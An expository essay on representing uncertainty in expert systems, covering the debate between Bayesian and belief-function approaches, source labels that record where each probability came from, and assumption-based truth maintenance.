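In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, which opened a debate in *Statistical Science* about uncertainty in expert systems, Shafer (1987) argues that most applications lack some of the inputs that a Bayesian analysis requires. Belief functions are less strict, but they too need more structure than a collection of separate rules provides. Shafer thinks the real challenge is to build systems that can design their own probability arguments.

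In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) argues that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and that it can do whatever any alternative can, but better. He supports this with axioms and with scoring rules, which penalise people for inaccurate probabilities.

A scoring rule shows why this position is strong. Suppose people state one number for "slippery" and another for "not slippery", and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. With Fred's .8 and 0, the penalty is .04 if the streets are slippery and 1.64 if they aren't. With .9 and .1, it is lower in both cases, at .02 and 1.62. For any pair of numbers that doesn't add up to one, some pair that does has a lower penalty whether or not the streets are slippery.

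A similar argument comes from betting. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, will lose 20 cents by buying both. Probabilities that obey the usual rules are called coherent, and they protect against such losses.

Coherent probabilities are also always available in one sense, because an interviewer can ask anyone what odds they would accept on anything. Shafer and Tversky see this as an advantage, but also as a weakness because people can answer without examining any evidence. They add that questions about betting tend to be distracting, for example by drawing attention to how much an opponent knows.

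Lindley's arguments work well against degrees of belief that people use as forecasts or betting rates. But coherence only requires probabilities to be consistent with each other, whether or not they are based on evidence. A person who assigns .3 and .7 in the slippery-streets example is as coherent as one who assigns .9 and .1, and the scoring rule can't be used to rank them until someone checks the streets. So even if Lindley is right that every uncertainty should have a coherent probability, users still have reason to ask which probabilities have recorded evidence.

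Lindley (1990) compares statisticians to surveyors, who measure angles and then calculate by the rules of geometry. Shafer and Tversky instead use surveying to make a point about design, since a surveyor chooses which angles and lengths to measure according to how accurately each can be measured. Two surveyors who disagree can measure the same field again, but Shafer and Tversky consider a probability judgment "a creation, not a discovery", so people who disagree about one can only re-examine the evidence and the argument.

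Spiegelhalter (1987) makes a more practical case for probability in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine*, arguing that a coherent approach, carefully applied, can meet many of the demands on medical expert systems. He illustrates this with three projects. The issue also includes a *Comment* by Dempster and Kong (1987) and comments by Lindley and Spiegelhalter.

The abstracts of the three main articles contain no call for explanations at several levels or for marking judgments that lack specified evidence. Shafer did take an interest in explanation in another article from the same year. *Modifiable Combining Functions* (Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy, 1987) brings together two common approaches to combining evidence, partly to make knowledge about the combination easier to explain and modify. But users who know how a system combines its numbers may still not know where those numbers came from.

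### Pearl's objections to belief functions

Judea Pearl, who helped develop Bayesian networks, made some of the most detailed criticisms of belief functions. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he defends those criticisms against several replies in a 1992 journal discussion.

Pearl's basic complaint is that a belief function gives the probability that the evidence proves a claim, while people usually want the probability that the claim is true. Fred's .8 is the probability that his remark is the kind that guarantees that the streets are slippery. Pearl adds that analysts often know things belief functions can't express, for example that one event is more probable than another or that two events are independent.

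Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, defend belief functions as a generalised form of probability that represents ignorance by an interval of possible values. According to Pearl, they also consider the probability that the evidence implies a claim to be the best information an analyst has. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* defends belief functions differently, by comparing likelihood and justification to height and weight, which are related but distinct. A court, for example, may care how well the evidence justifies a verdict as well as how likely the verdict is to be true. This defence is plausible as long as nobody reads the .8 as the chance of slipping.

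A puzzle about three prisoners challenges the idea that belief functions represent ignorance by an interval. Art, Bob and Carl each have a one-in-three chance of execution. A guard knows which of them will be executed but may not reveal Art's fate. Art persuades the guard to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

If Bob is the victim, the guard has to name Carl. If Art is the victim, the guard can name either of the others. Let g be the probability that he names Carl when Art is the victim. By Bayes' theorem, once the guard names Carl, the probability that Art will be executed is g/(1 + g), which ranges from 0 to ½. If g = ½, it stays at ⅓. Shafer points out in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that Art may have no evidence that g = ½, and in that case he has no good Bayesian argument.

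Dempster's rule removes Carl and divides the remaining belief equally, so the belief function gives Art's probability of execution as exactly ½. The Bayesian formula gives the same answer only if g is 1, meaning that the guard would always name Carl when he had a choice. The belief function therefore doesn't show that g is unknown, as a range would.

Shafer holds that Dempster's rule doesn't apply here. He distinguishes permanent links, which hold whatever the evidence turns out to be, from transitory ones, which depend on the particular evidence. He says the rule shouldn't be used to combine belief functions if more than one of them has a permanent link. Pearl finds this distinction hard to define and test, and asks for a criterion that would exclude the prisoners example without also excluding most practical uses. Pearl has the stronger case, at least for an automatic system, because a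 program needs a test it can apply, even if a person may notice without one that the rule is unsuitable.

Pearl also questions whether belief functions are worth the trouble if people must convert them into ordinary probabilities before making a decision. Philippe Smets, another contributor to the discussion, proposed converting them by dividing uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities. This turns Fred's .8 into .9, the same answer the Bayesian formula gives when p and q are both .5. The conversion therefore brings back numbers without evidence at the last step. Delaying them still has some benefit, because the user can see that .8 came from experience with Fred and .1 from a convention.

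Pearl suggests translating belief functions into likelihoods and combining them with a reasonable prior. One translation gives Fred's remark a likelihood ratio of 1/.2, or 5, because the remark is always compatible with slippery streets but is compatible with safe ones only when Fred is careless. With a prior of .1, the probability of slippery streets becomes .36. Shafer's Bayesian formula gives the same result with q = 1/6, but nobody has offered any evidence for that value.

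### Objections to the distinction itself

It is hard to think of a judgment that uses no evidence. A physician who gives a probability of .8 without explanation has still seen patients and read textbooks. An undocumented judgment is therefore defined as one whose evidence was not recorded, and telling a user that such a number has no evidence would usually be false.

The record must also contain evidence about the probability itself. Pearl observes that the word "if" normally introduces general knowledge rather than a particular observation. The .8 in Rule 009 expresses general knowledge about gram-negative cocci, so its record should list studies or past cases. A gram stain from the current patient is evidence that the rule applies but not that the .8 is right.

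A more serious objection is that experts may be unable to state their evidence. Clancey's physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed. Shafer and Tversky partly avoid this problem by not requiring evidence to be stated as facts. They let people point to it, as in "our memory as to how frequently similar projects are completed". Shafer likewise says that the five items about his house are only summaries, because he relied on what he saw, his impression of the neighbour and his memory of other buildings.

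Citing remembered cases as the source of a probability is better than citing nothing, because it tells a reader what kind of evidence to look for. A colleague could compare "about thirty patients at this hospital" with the hospital's files. "Clinical experience" is too vague to check this way, so a probability with only that description should count as undocumented, however good the expert. The label is not a judgment of the expert's skill, and a user can still choose to trust an expert who has excellent judgment but can't explain it.

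Requiring evidence for every probability also risks a regress. If the .98 for the concrete room needs evidence, so do the .80 for the partition and the memory of other buildings that supports it. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, someone has to judge that they resemble a chance of .80 rather than .75, and Shafer accepts that this comparison is subjective. Every constructed judgment therefore rests on smaller judgments that are not themselves derived.

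This makes the distinction a matter of degree, but still useful. A reader who disputes the .80 can examine the partition, but wouldn't know where to look with a bare .98. It makes sense for an expert system to require a record for each number that somebody enters and to let users decide whether to go further. Clancey's explanations similarly stopped when they reached something the listener already accepted.

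People can also invent a list of evidence after choosing the number, which is harder to detect. Shafer's own examples can be suspected of this. The analyst of the swimming race first judged the outcome in words and later supplied the numbers for the simplest design. Shafer and Tversky also chose their fossil numbers to match an argument whose conclusion they already knew. They ask themselves whether they really judged the physical differences to be 100 times more likely with separate species or arrived at the figure in some other way.

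Shafer notes that Bayesians often do something similar when they obtain what they call the new evidence first and then search for older evidence on which to base their priors. This order is acceptable if the search is fair, but it lets them choose priors that produce the answer they want.

A date on each record would show whether the list came before or after the number. It would also help to ask a second expert to assess the same list without seeing the first expert's answer. If the second expert arrives at .4, the first expert probably didn't derive the .8 from the list. A list written afterwards isn't good evidence of how the expert reached the number, but a critic can still check its items and look for omissions.

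### Imprecise, subjective and badly calibrated numbers

An imprecise probability can still be well documented. An expert can give a range of .7 to .9 and list 40 supporting cases, or give .7364 and list nothing. *The Measurement of Belief*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, describes a common unease about always asking for the next decimal of a prior. Ranges can relieve this unease, but their bounds also need supporting evidence. Walley (1996) compares several measures of uncertainty for expert systems, emphasizing a theory of lower bounds.

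Shafer shows this with a burglar whom the police have traced to a rooming house with five roomers. The trace supports "one of the roomers did it" to degree .95. Two of the roomers have airtight alibis. If the detective assumes only that the five have a combined probability of at least .95, the lower bound for the remaining three falls to zero. If the detective also assumes that all five were equally likely, the lower bound is .92. With nineteen alibis among twenty roomers, the same assumption gives a lower bound of .49 for the last roomer. The useful bounds depend on the assumption of equal prior chances, which may have no evidence behind it beyond the symmetry of the case.

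A belief function avoids the assumption and assigns the full .95 to whoever remains. Shafer regards this as an advantage, and it seems reasonable when two of five people have alibis. Assigning the full .95 to the last of twenty roomers is harder to accept, because nineteen alibis might also make a detective wonder whether the trace was wrong.

A subjective probability can still be documented. Fred's .8 involves a personal judgment that today's remark resembles his earlier ones, but anyone can ask about those earlier remarks. Even a number from an objective count is undocumented if nobody wrote down who counted what. If a label used "subjective" and "undocumented" as synonyms, readers couldn't use it to tell an expert who explains an estimate from one who doesn't.

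Finally, a constructed judgment can be badly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of .8, for example, don't happen about 80 percent of the time. Shafer and Tversky describe how naval experts searched the Atlantic for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968 and found it that October. The experts wrote nine scenarios for the disaster, assigned each a probability and combined these with uncertainties about the submarine's course, speed and position to get a probability for each of about 400 squares of the seabed. They also estimated the chance that their cameras and other instruments would detect the submarine if it was in the square they were searching, and they lowered a square's probability after each unsuccessful search. Their documentation was far better than that of most expert systems, but they overestimated the chance of detection.

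## Labels that say where a number came from

The experts in the search for the *Scorpion* wrote down the chance of detection separately from their other numbers, so anyone who studies the search can see which estimate was too high. An expert system needs to keep similar records. It can do this with source labels, which are marks stored with numbers to show where they came from, such as a study, case records, an expert's opinion or a default.

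A one-word label like "expert" is better than nothing, but it gives a critic little to check. A full label records the number's origin, who judged it, the evidence, the method, the date and anything that is missing. The table shows two full labels from an invented system that advises a hospital on meningitis.

| Entry | Documented probability | Undocumented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A gram-negative coccus in spinal fluid is *Neisseria* | A patient with *Neisseria* meningitis has a rash |
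| Value | .82 | .60 |
| Origin | Case records | Expert's opinion |
| Who judged | Head of the hospital laboratory | Consultant in infectious diseases |
| Evidence | 50 consecutive samples from 2019 to 2024, of which 41 grew *Neisseria* | None recorded beyond "clinical experience" |
| Method | 41 divided by 50 | None recorded |
| Date | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| Missing | Samples from babies under one year old | Evidence and method; the interviewer asked for both, and the consultant could not supply them |

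The laboratory can recount the 50 samples. A statistician can work out that a sample this small is compatible with any probability from about .69 to .90, and a physician treating a baby can see that the figure may not apply. Nobody can check the .60 in these ways. It is undocumented because its evidence is missing, not because it is an expert's opinion.

The last row affects what the hospital should do next. The consultant has already tried and failed to name her evidence, so there is little point in asking again, and somebody should count rashes in the patient files instead. If nobody had asked her, a phone call might be enough. If the label were empty, the hospital couldn't tell whether anyone had asked her.

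### Storing the source beside the number

In the late 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers debated what information to store with a number, after Alessandro Saffiotti reviewed the main methods for handling uncertainty. *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, contains comments on his review from several specialists, including Spiegelhalter. Spiegelhalter thought Saffiotti had treated verbal descriptions of uncertainty as explicit and numbers as implicit, and asked what could be more explicit than "a number together with a representation of its source". A system that stored both could calculate with the numbers and justify its conclusion in words, by describing where the numbers came from and how precise they are.

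Spiegelhalter would express a number's precision by treating the probability as an unknown quantity with its own probability distribution. This is useful, but a precise number may still have no recorded evidence, so a label needs separate entries for precision and evidence.

Saffiotti answered his critics in a rejoinder. In *The treatment of uncertainty in AI*, he treats uncertainty as knowledge about knowledge. He would build a knowledge base from bricks with two compartments, one for an item of knowledge and one for information about it. Rule 009 would go in the first compartment, and the second would hold its .8 and a record of the other items on which the rule depends. One part of the program uses the first compartment to solve problems, and another uses the second to manage uncertainty.

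A source label needs one more level than this, because it describes the .8, which itself describes the rule. Saffiotti's second compartment could hold a label, but his scheme would work just as well without one.

In his reply to Spiegelhalter, Saffiotti argues that even a number with its source suits only some kinds of uncertainty. Experts often can't easily put what they know into numbers, and then it may not be sensible to ask them to. He accepts that a number and its source together suit a much wider range of problems than either alone. Saffiotti has a good point, since pressing a reluctant expert for a figure can easily produce an undocumented one. But a program that has to calculate needs some number, and a builder who can't get one from an expert will probably invent it. Spiegelhalter's proposal would at least let the user see that the number was invented.

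Clark also reprints Piero Bonissone's 1987 list of thirteen requirements for handling uncertainty, several of which resemble parts of a label. Bonissone wanted systems to represent the reasons for and against each hypothesis and the amount of evidence on each side. He also wanted them to represent ignorance separately from conflicting information. Finally, he wanted users to be able to trace how a system combined its uncertainties, so that they could resolve contradictions and understand why it supported a conclusion.

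None of the thirteen requirements covers who supplied a number, when, or on what evidence. A system could arguably meet them all with invented numbers, as long as it kept track of how it used them. Bonissone's requirement about ignorance concerns ignorance about the hypothesis, so it doesn't cover this either. For example, the consultant may know a great deal about rashes but have no recorded evidence for .60.

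### Cohen's recorded reasons

Paul Cohen and his group at the University of Massachusetts wanted to replace the number itself with endorsements, which are recorded reasons to believe or disbelieve something. Rome Air Development Center's *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) presents their work. The group considered a degree of belief to be a summary of such reasons, and objected that the summary hides what a person could do about the uncertainty. For example, a belief of .6 could reflect evidence from a faulty sensor, which someone could repair, or from too few cases, which someone could fix by collecting more.

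For the same reason, the group preferred "As far as I know, you are healthy" to "I'm pretty sure you're healthy". The patient can tell from the first statement that the doubt comes from the limits of the speaker's knowledge.

The group's first program, SOLOMON, reasoned about investment advice and used five classes of endorsement:

- Rule endorsements concern a rule, for example that one of its conditions may be too strict.
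- Data endorsements concern what somebody has reported. People often describe their own tolerance of risk conservatively, for instance.
- Task endorsements give reasons for doing a piece of work, such as that it may corroborate a conclusion.
- Conclusion endorsements concern a result, for example that other evidence agrees with it.
- Resolution endorsements record how the program dealt with a difficulty. If no rule reached the desired conclusion, SOLOMON could drop a condition from a rule and record that it had done so.

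SOLOMON also checked whether a belief was certain enough for the task. A used-car salesman's word may be good enough for last night's football score, but not when he has money at stake. This is a good reason for a label to identify who supplied a number.

Combining reasons is harder than combining numbers. In SOLOMON, a conclusion inherited every endorsement of its premises, so the lists of reasons soon grew long and included some that were no longer relevant to the conclusion. The group therefore gave its next program, HMMM, rules for removing reasons.

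HMMM works out what a computer user is trying to do. In one example, the user has one of two plans. Plan 1 consists of the actions a, b and c, and plan 2 of b, d and e. The user does a, then b, then d. If the user is following plan 2, the first action must have been a mistake. The program collects these reasons for and against plan 2:

| Reason | Direction | After combining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting plan 2 at b interrupts the plan that a began | Against | Erased |
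| b could be a mistake | Against | Erased |
| b also fits plan 1 | Against | Kept |
| d fits only plan 2 | For | Kept |
| d continues plan 2 after b | For | Kept |
| d could be a mistake | Against | Kept |

Two rules produce the last column. The first is that when two consecutive actions belong to the same plan, the program erases the suspicion that the first action was a mistake. The second is that when an action could belong to either plan and the next action continues the new one, the program erases the objection that the new plan interrupted the old one.

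HMMM ranks the possible plans by sorting them into "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely", using conditions the designer chooses. Cohen's group suggests that a plan might be likely if two different supporting reasons corroborate each other, and unlikely if there is any opposing reason. Plan 2 in the table meets both conditions, so the designer would also have to decide which one takes priority. The group accepts that no set of endorsements or combining rules is the correct one.

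Erasing a reason also seemed too drastic, since a suspicion can weaken without disappearing. The group therefore gave the endorsements numerical weights, which brought back one of their objections to degrees of belief, that nobody knew where the numbers came from. They later reported that a similar question had held up their work: "Where do endorsements come from, and what do they mean?" They worried that a complicated field would require dozens of endorsements and ways of combining them.

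In his comment on Saffiotti's review, Cohen argued that a theory of uncertainty should focus less on how strongly a system believes something and more on what it does in an uncertain situation. Saffiotti replied that a system that works with others, including its human users, has to be able to communicate and explain its uncertainty. Endorsements are well suited to explaining uncertainty, but they are a poor replacement for arithmetic. They would be more useful as entries in a label, because the program could combine the numbers by the usual methods and still show the reasons on request.

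### Grades, codes and written standards

Policy decisions often depend on quantities that lack good measurements, so environmental scientists have a practical reason to label their numbers. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) describes part of a notation that gives every quantity five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the laboratory's result, the numeral is .82, the unit is the share of samples, and the spread is .69 to .90. The assessment is a judgment of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree describes how people produced it.

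PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, explains how to grade a pedigree. Experts score the number from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria, using a table that describes each level in words. The criteria depend on the kind of information. For a probability, they might be the number of cases, the quality of the method and whether anyone has checked the result. The .82 might score 3 for number of cases, and the .60 might score 0.

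*Towards a Synthesis* applies the method to three environmental case studies and argues that statistical analysis captures only part of a model's uncertainty. PBL likewise warns against assuming that pedigree and spread are correlated. Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) propose simpler grades, from statistically valid estimates to informed guesses, that an analyst can carry through a calculation.

Biologists use a different approach in the Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do. Its curators label the kind of evidence and not its strength. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, every annotation, or statement about a gene's product, needs a reference and an evidence code. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* divides the codes into six groups:

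- experimental evidence, such as a direct test or the effect of a mutation
- phylogenetic evidence, which comes from the evolutionary relationships between genes
- computational evidence, such as similarity between two gene sequences
- statements by authors
- judgments by curators
- annotations that a computer generates and no curator reviews

Gene Ontology's codes for authors' statements include one for the closest equivalent of an undocumented judgment. If an author cites a source for a statement, the curator uses the code "traceable author statement". If the author gives neither results nor a reference, the curator uses *Non-traceable Author Statement (NAS)*. In Gene Ontology's example, a 2001 paper states that a protein called CELF3 binds to pre-mRNA (the first, unedited copy of a gene's instructions) but offers nothing to support this. There was no better published evidence at the time,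 so a curator entered the statement with the NAS code. The paper's authors are experts and may well be right, but readers who see the code know that the paper won't lead them to the evidence.

US intelligence agencies give their analysts written standards rather than a set of codes. The standards were tightened after a flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that expressed confidence without explaining it. The search after the 2003 invasion found no weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of whether analysts properly express their uncertainty, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, instructed analysts to give their level of confidence and explain its basis.

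The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, replaced this directive with *Analytic Standards* (2015). *Analytic Standards* requires analysts to separate information from their sources, assumptions that support or frame an argument, and judgments, which are the conclusions. Analysts have to state an assumption explicitly if an argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would follow if the assumption were false.

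The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, while "high confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind an assessment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction is useful because the same probability can have strong or weak support. Someone who has tested a coin can give heads a probability of .5 with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a .5 chance of winning, but should have little confidence in that figure.

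### Attaching evidence to a network

These schemes label quantities, statements about genes and written assessments, but *Clinical Evidence Framework for Bayesian Networks*, by Perkins and colleagues, applies the idea directly to an expert system's probabilities. Its example is a network that predicts coagulopathy, the clotting disorder in Kyrimi and colleagues' case of the injured patient.

The framework is a database that accompanies the network. Its users can attach evidence to a variable, an arrow between two variables, a table of probabilities or a whole section of the network. Each item of evidence supports the network, conflicts with it or concerns something the builders left out. Each item has one or more sources, which can be publications, datasets or experts. The database generates web pages where clinicians can click through the network and read the evidence.

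One table in a simplified version gives probabilities for hypoperfusion, an inadequate supply of oxygen to the tissues: .74 for none, .17 for a compensated state and .09 for an uncompensated one. The record lists the source as data on 600 patients and the method as expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that can estimate probabilities when some of the data are missing. The method matters because clinicians can't observe hypoperfusion directly and have to infer it from tests. A reader who saw only "600 patients" might think that someone had counted 444 of them with no hypoperfusion.

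The framework can also record evidence that the network doesn't use. The simplified network treats lactate, a substance in the blood, as a sign of hypoperfusion, and the database lists two publications in support. One also reports that heavy drinking can raise lactate by itself. The network has no variable for alcohol, so the builders recorded drinking as an excluded cause. A physician with a drunk patient could learn from this entry, but not from the probability table alone, that a high lactate level may be misleading.

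### Marking missing evidence

A critic who wants to find a system's undocumented numbers needs a scheme that marks missing evidence as clearly as it marks the evidence that exists. The schemes differ a good deal on this:

| Scheme | Evidence exists | Evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements (Rome Air Development Center) | Recorded reasons for and against | A reason can mention the gap, but no rule requires it |
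| Pedigree scores (PBL) | Scores up to 4 | A low score, which can also mean weak evidence |
| Evidence codes (Gene Ontology) | A code for the kind of evidence, with a reference | Separate codes for an untraceable statement and an unsuccessful search |
| Intelligence standards (ODNI) | A description of the sources | A stated assumption, if the gap is important |
| Network framework (Yet and colleagues) | Linked evidence and sources | No link, which a search can find |

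The Gene Ontology has the clearest system. According to its *No biological Data available (ND) evidence code*, the code ND means that a curator looked for information on some aspect of a gene and had found none by the date of the entry. If a gene has no annotation at all, readers can't conclude that its role is unknown, because perhaps nobody has searched yet. FlyBase's *Use of the ND evidence code for Gene Ontology (GO) terms* (2002), still part of the fruit-fly database's June 2026 release, explains that a curator has examined both the literature and the gene's sequence. The date of an entry is important because a search from 2002 may have missed twenty years of research.

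If experiments disagree about what a gene does and nobody has settled the matter, curators can also record the conflict by entering both a statement and its negation. The database therefore keeps ignorance separate from conflict, as Bonissone requires, although it contains no degrees of belief.

A pedigree score is less precise about what is missing. A 0 could describe an estimate from a poor study or a guess with no study behind it, and a user would want to handle these differently. A scorer also can't honestly grade a number's origin if nobody knows the origin. Adding an "origin unknown" entry outside the scale from 0 to 4 would be a simple remedy.

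The intelligence standards cover gaps only when they are important to an argument, and analysts describe them in prose. This suits a report read from start to finish, but it would not help an engineer who needs a list of every undocumented number in a network with thousands of them.

Yet and colleagues designed their framework with such lists in mind. They print a short database query that finds every arrow in the network without supporting evidence, and changing one word would make it list probability tables instead. But the query would miss many undocumented judgments, because the framework accepts an expert as a source. If the consultant's .60 had an entry naming her as its source, the query would not list it, even though the entry contained no evidence. An additional code like the Gene Ontology's "non-traceable" would solve this.

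### Whether the labels are worth the trouble

Labelling every number can take a lot of work. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, so if each label takes five minutes to write, one variable takes more than two and a half hours. Using one label for a whole table, as in the framework by Yet and colleagues, takes much less time and is reasonable when all 32 numbers come from the same dataset or interview. Marking every number "not yet checked" until somebody fills in its label takes almost no work, and it shows the user where the gaps are even if nobody ever has time to close them.

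A false label may be worse than a blank one, and people have reasons to fill in labels badly. PBL warns that people tend to give high pedigree scores to numbers that they or their institute helped to produce, and recommends an open process with trained facilitators. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that the standards for intelligence analysts could become a "performative" exercise. The same could happen in a hospital if a tired consultant entered "clinical experience" as the source for dozens of numbers.

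Software can catch some careless entries. The Gene Ontology's automatic checks require each annotation to have evidence and a reference, and they reject references to retracted papers. But they can't establish that a paper supports the statement, so a person has to read it. For an expert system, it would probably be enough to pick a few labels at random and try to find the evidence. If a label cites 50 samples from a laboratory that can't produce them, the other labels from that laboratory are worth checking more closely.

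Some experts may prefer to give no number rather than see it marked "undocumented". The builder would then have to use a default, and the consultant's .60 is probably better than an arbitrary .5. Experts have more reason to cooperate if the label is not a criticism. PBL lists reading low scores as a sign of bad research among the common mistakes, since the scores describe the limits of knowledge in a field. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Some experts may even be relieved to be asked for evidence. Cohen's group expected people to find it easier to give reasons for their uncertainty than to give numbers.

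The worst outcome would be for readers to ignore the labels. Yet and colleagues asked 16 people at a regular trauma meeting in London what they thought of the evidence framework. Fifteen were clinicians, none of whom had helped build the network. After a half-hour tutorial and demonstration, the participants rated their agreement with 18 statements.

All participants agreed they need a way to review the evidence behind a model. Three-quarters said they would be unlikely to use a model with good published results if its evidence was unclear. About 85 percent said they would be unlikely to use an accurate model containing variables that did not fit the best available evidence. Participants also considered the framework useful and practical.

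These answers show that clinicians like the idea of labels, but not that they would read them. The participants had just watched the developers' presentation and made no decisions about patients. Kyrimi and colleagues' explanations did not change what clinicians would do next, and labels could easily fail to change it too, especially if readers have to open another page to find them.

The answers also point to the opposite danger, because if clinicians would turn down an accurate model when they can't see its evidence, they might also dismiss an accurate probability because of its label. An experiment should therefore include both right and wrong numbers among those marked "undocumented". The label would be working as intended if participants checked both kinds but rejected only the wrong ones. If they rejected the right ones too, patients would miss good advice because of the label.

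A network built mostly from experts' estimates might have "undocumented" on nearly every line, and readers would soon stop noticing the label. A physician treating one patient mainly needs to see it on numbers that could change the advice.

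## Tracing a conclusion back to undocumented numbers

A physician who reads "probable *Neisseria*, start treatment" sees no source labels, because the labels are attached only to the numbers used in the calculation. The program could copy the mark "undocumented" onto everything it computes from a marked number, but then nearly every conclusion would be marked.

*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013) describes a network of 932 probabilities for staging cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet). Before the system has any data about a patient, 206 of the probabilities can affect the estimated stage. If one probability in a hundred were undocumented, scattered at random, the chance that all 206 were documented would be .99^206, or about .13. For one patient, 826 probabilities had some effect, so the chance that all were documented would be about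 1 in 4,000. The system would mark almost every patient's result, even if the undocumented numbers barely affected it.

To be more selective, a program has to determine whether a conclusion would hold without the undocumented number or, if the calculation requires that number, how much changing it would alter the answer. Researchers have worked on both problems, mostly separately.

### Reasons in place of numbers

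A truth maintenance system is a program that records the reasons for each conclusion so that it can withdraw the conclusion if the reasons fail. Jon Doyle, who designed an early one, wanted expert systems to use such reasons instead of certainty factors. In *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983), he proposes rules of the form "A without B gives C", where the program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. For example, a gram-negative coccus without evidence of a faulty stain gives *Neisseria*. This conclusion is a reasoned assumption, which the program uses until somebody reports a problem with the stain.

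Doyle noticed that experts state rules readily but hesitate over the numbers, and that their answers can vary with their mood or the day of the week. Most systems also performed the same when their designers changed the numbers by less than 30 percent. Doyle suspected that a factor such as .3 often stands in for exceptions that the expert knows but hasn't listed. A trace of certainty factors can "simply explain numbers with more numbers", but a critic can check a list of exceptions. The system also keeps a corrected rule with the reason it was defeated, which leaves an audit trail.

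This would remove some undocumented numbers, but not every number stands for a list of exceptions. A laboratory that finds *Neisseria* in 41 of 50 samples may not know how the other nine differed. Doyle admits to having no complete solution for probabilities that come from measurement.

Doyle also suggests a way to derive degrees of belief from the reasons. The program finds every acceptable set of conclusions and halves a set's weight for each extra statement in it. Suppose the reasons allow either "not c" alone, or c together with either d or "not d". The three sets have weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, so c has a degree of belief of ½. But if "not c" had one further consequence, all three sets would be the same size, and the belief in c would rise to ⅔ without any new evidence about c. These degrees of belief come from a convention about counting statements, so they would need a source label too.

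### Sets of assumptions

Doyle's original truth maintenance system (TMS) marks each statement as believed or not believed and keeps only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* that this makes it hard to drop an assumption temporarily and see what remains. His alternative gives every conclusion a dependency label that lists the sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows.

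Suppose a hospital's program concludes C, that a patient has *Neisseria* meningitis. The patient has a rash, and the laboratory has seen a gram-negative coccus in the spinal fluid. The program relies on three assumptions:

- A: this kind of rash means *Neisseria*. A consultant supplied this rule without recording any evidence.
- B: a gram-negative coccus in spinal fluid means *Neisseria*. The laboratory has documented this rule.
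- D: nobody mixed up the patient's sample with another.

C follows from A alone, or from B and D together, so its dependency label is {A}, {B, D}. If the hospital withdraws the undocumented A, the program deletes every set that contains it. The set {B, D} remains, so C is still supported. If {A} had been the only set, C would have lost its support.

The program builds these labels as it reasons. When a rule has two premises, the program merges each set in one premise's label with each set in the other's. It then discards any merged set that contains a known contradiction or includes everything in another set plus something more. If another line of reasoning reached C from A and B, for instance, the program would not add {A, B}, because A alone is enough. The program then passes each new set to the rules that use C as a premise.

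Discarding the larger sets can't make us miss a fully documented line of reasoning. If every assumption in {A, B} were documented, A would be documented, and the smaller set {A} would already give C documented support.

De Kleer calls a contradictory set a "nogood". If the laboratory found that B and D couldn't both be true, {B, D} would become a nogood and disappear from every label. C would then depend entirely on the consultant's undocumented rule, and the program could report this without repeating its reasoning.

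The main drawback is the amount of computation. With n assumptions, there are 2^n possible sets. The program stores only the smallest ones it needs, but labels can still grow quickly when many lines of reasoning cross, so it would probably be a bad idea to treat each of the 932 numbers in the oesophagus network as a separate assumption.

### Putting numbers on the assumptions

De Kleer's labels show that C still holds without A, but not how much weaker it becomes. D'Ambrosio (1987), in *Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management*, therefore attaches a number to each assumption. The program works with the sets of assumptions and uses the numbers only when somebody asks how certain a conclusion is. D'Ambrosio points out that conventional systems, which combine the numbers at every step, lose track of where the support came from.

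In the hospital example, suppose that A has support of .6, B has .82 and D has .95. The set {B, D} has support of .82 × .95 = .78. If {A} and {B, D} are independent, C lacks support only when both fail, so C has support of 1 − (.4 × .22) = .91. The user can also test A by substituting extreme values, as D'Ambrosio suggests. Setting A to 0, which is equivalent to removing it, gives .78, and setting it to 1 gives 1, so the support for C is at least .78 whatever the value of A.

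The sets also show when the program is about to count evidence twice. Suppose the laboratory runs another test, E, on the same sample, with support of .7. The sets {B, D} and {E, D} have support of .78 and .67, and combining them as if they were independent gives .93. But both sets contain D, so both fail if somebody mixed up the samples. The correct figure is .95 × (1 − .18 × .3) = .90, and further tests on that sample could never raise it above .95.

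D'Ambrosio's method removes duplicate sets but treats partly overlapping sets like these as independent, and D'Ambrosio was still looking for a better rule. *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning* (2013) avoids this error by working with every combination of true and false assumptions. It removes the contradictory combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest, much as Dempster's rule did for Fred and the thermometer. However, it requires the assumptions to be independent and to have known probabilities, so its conclusions can still depend on an undocumented number or an unexamined claim of independence.

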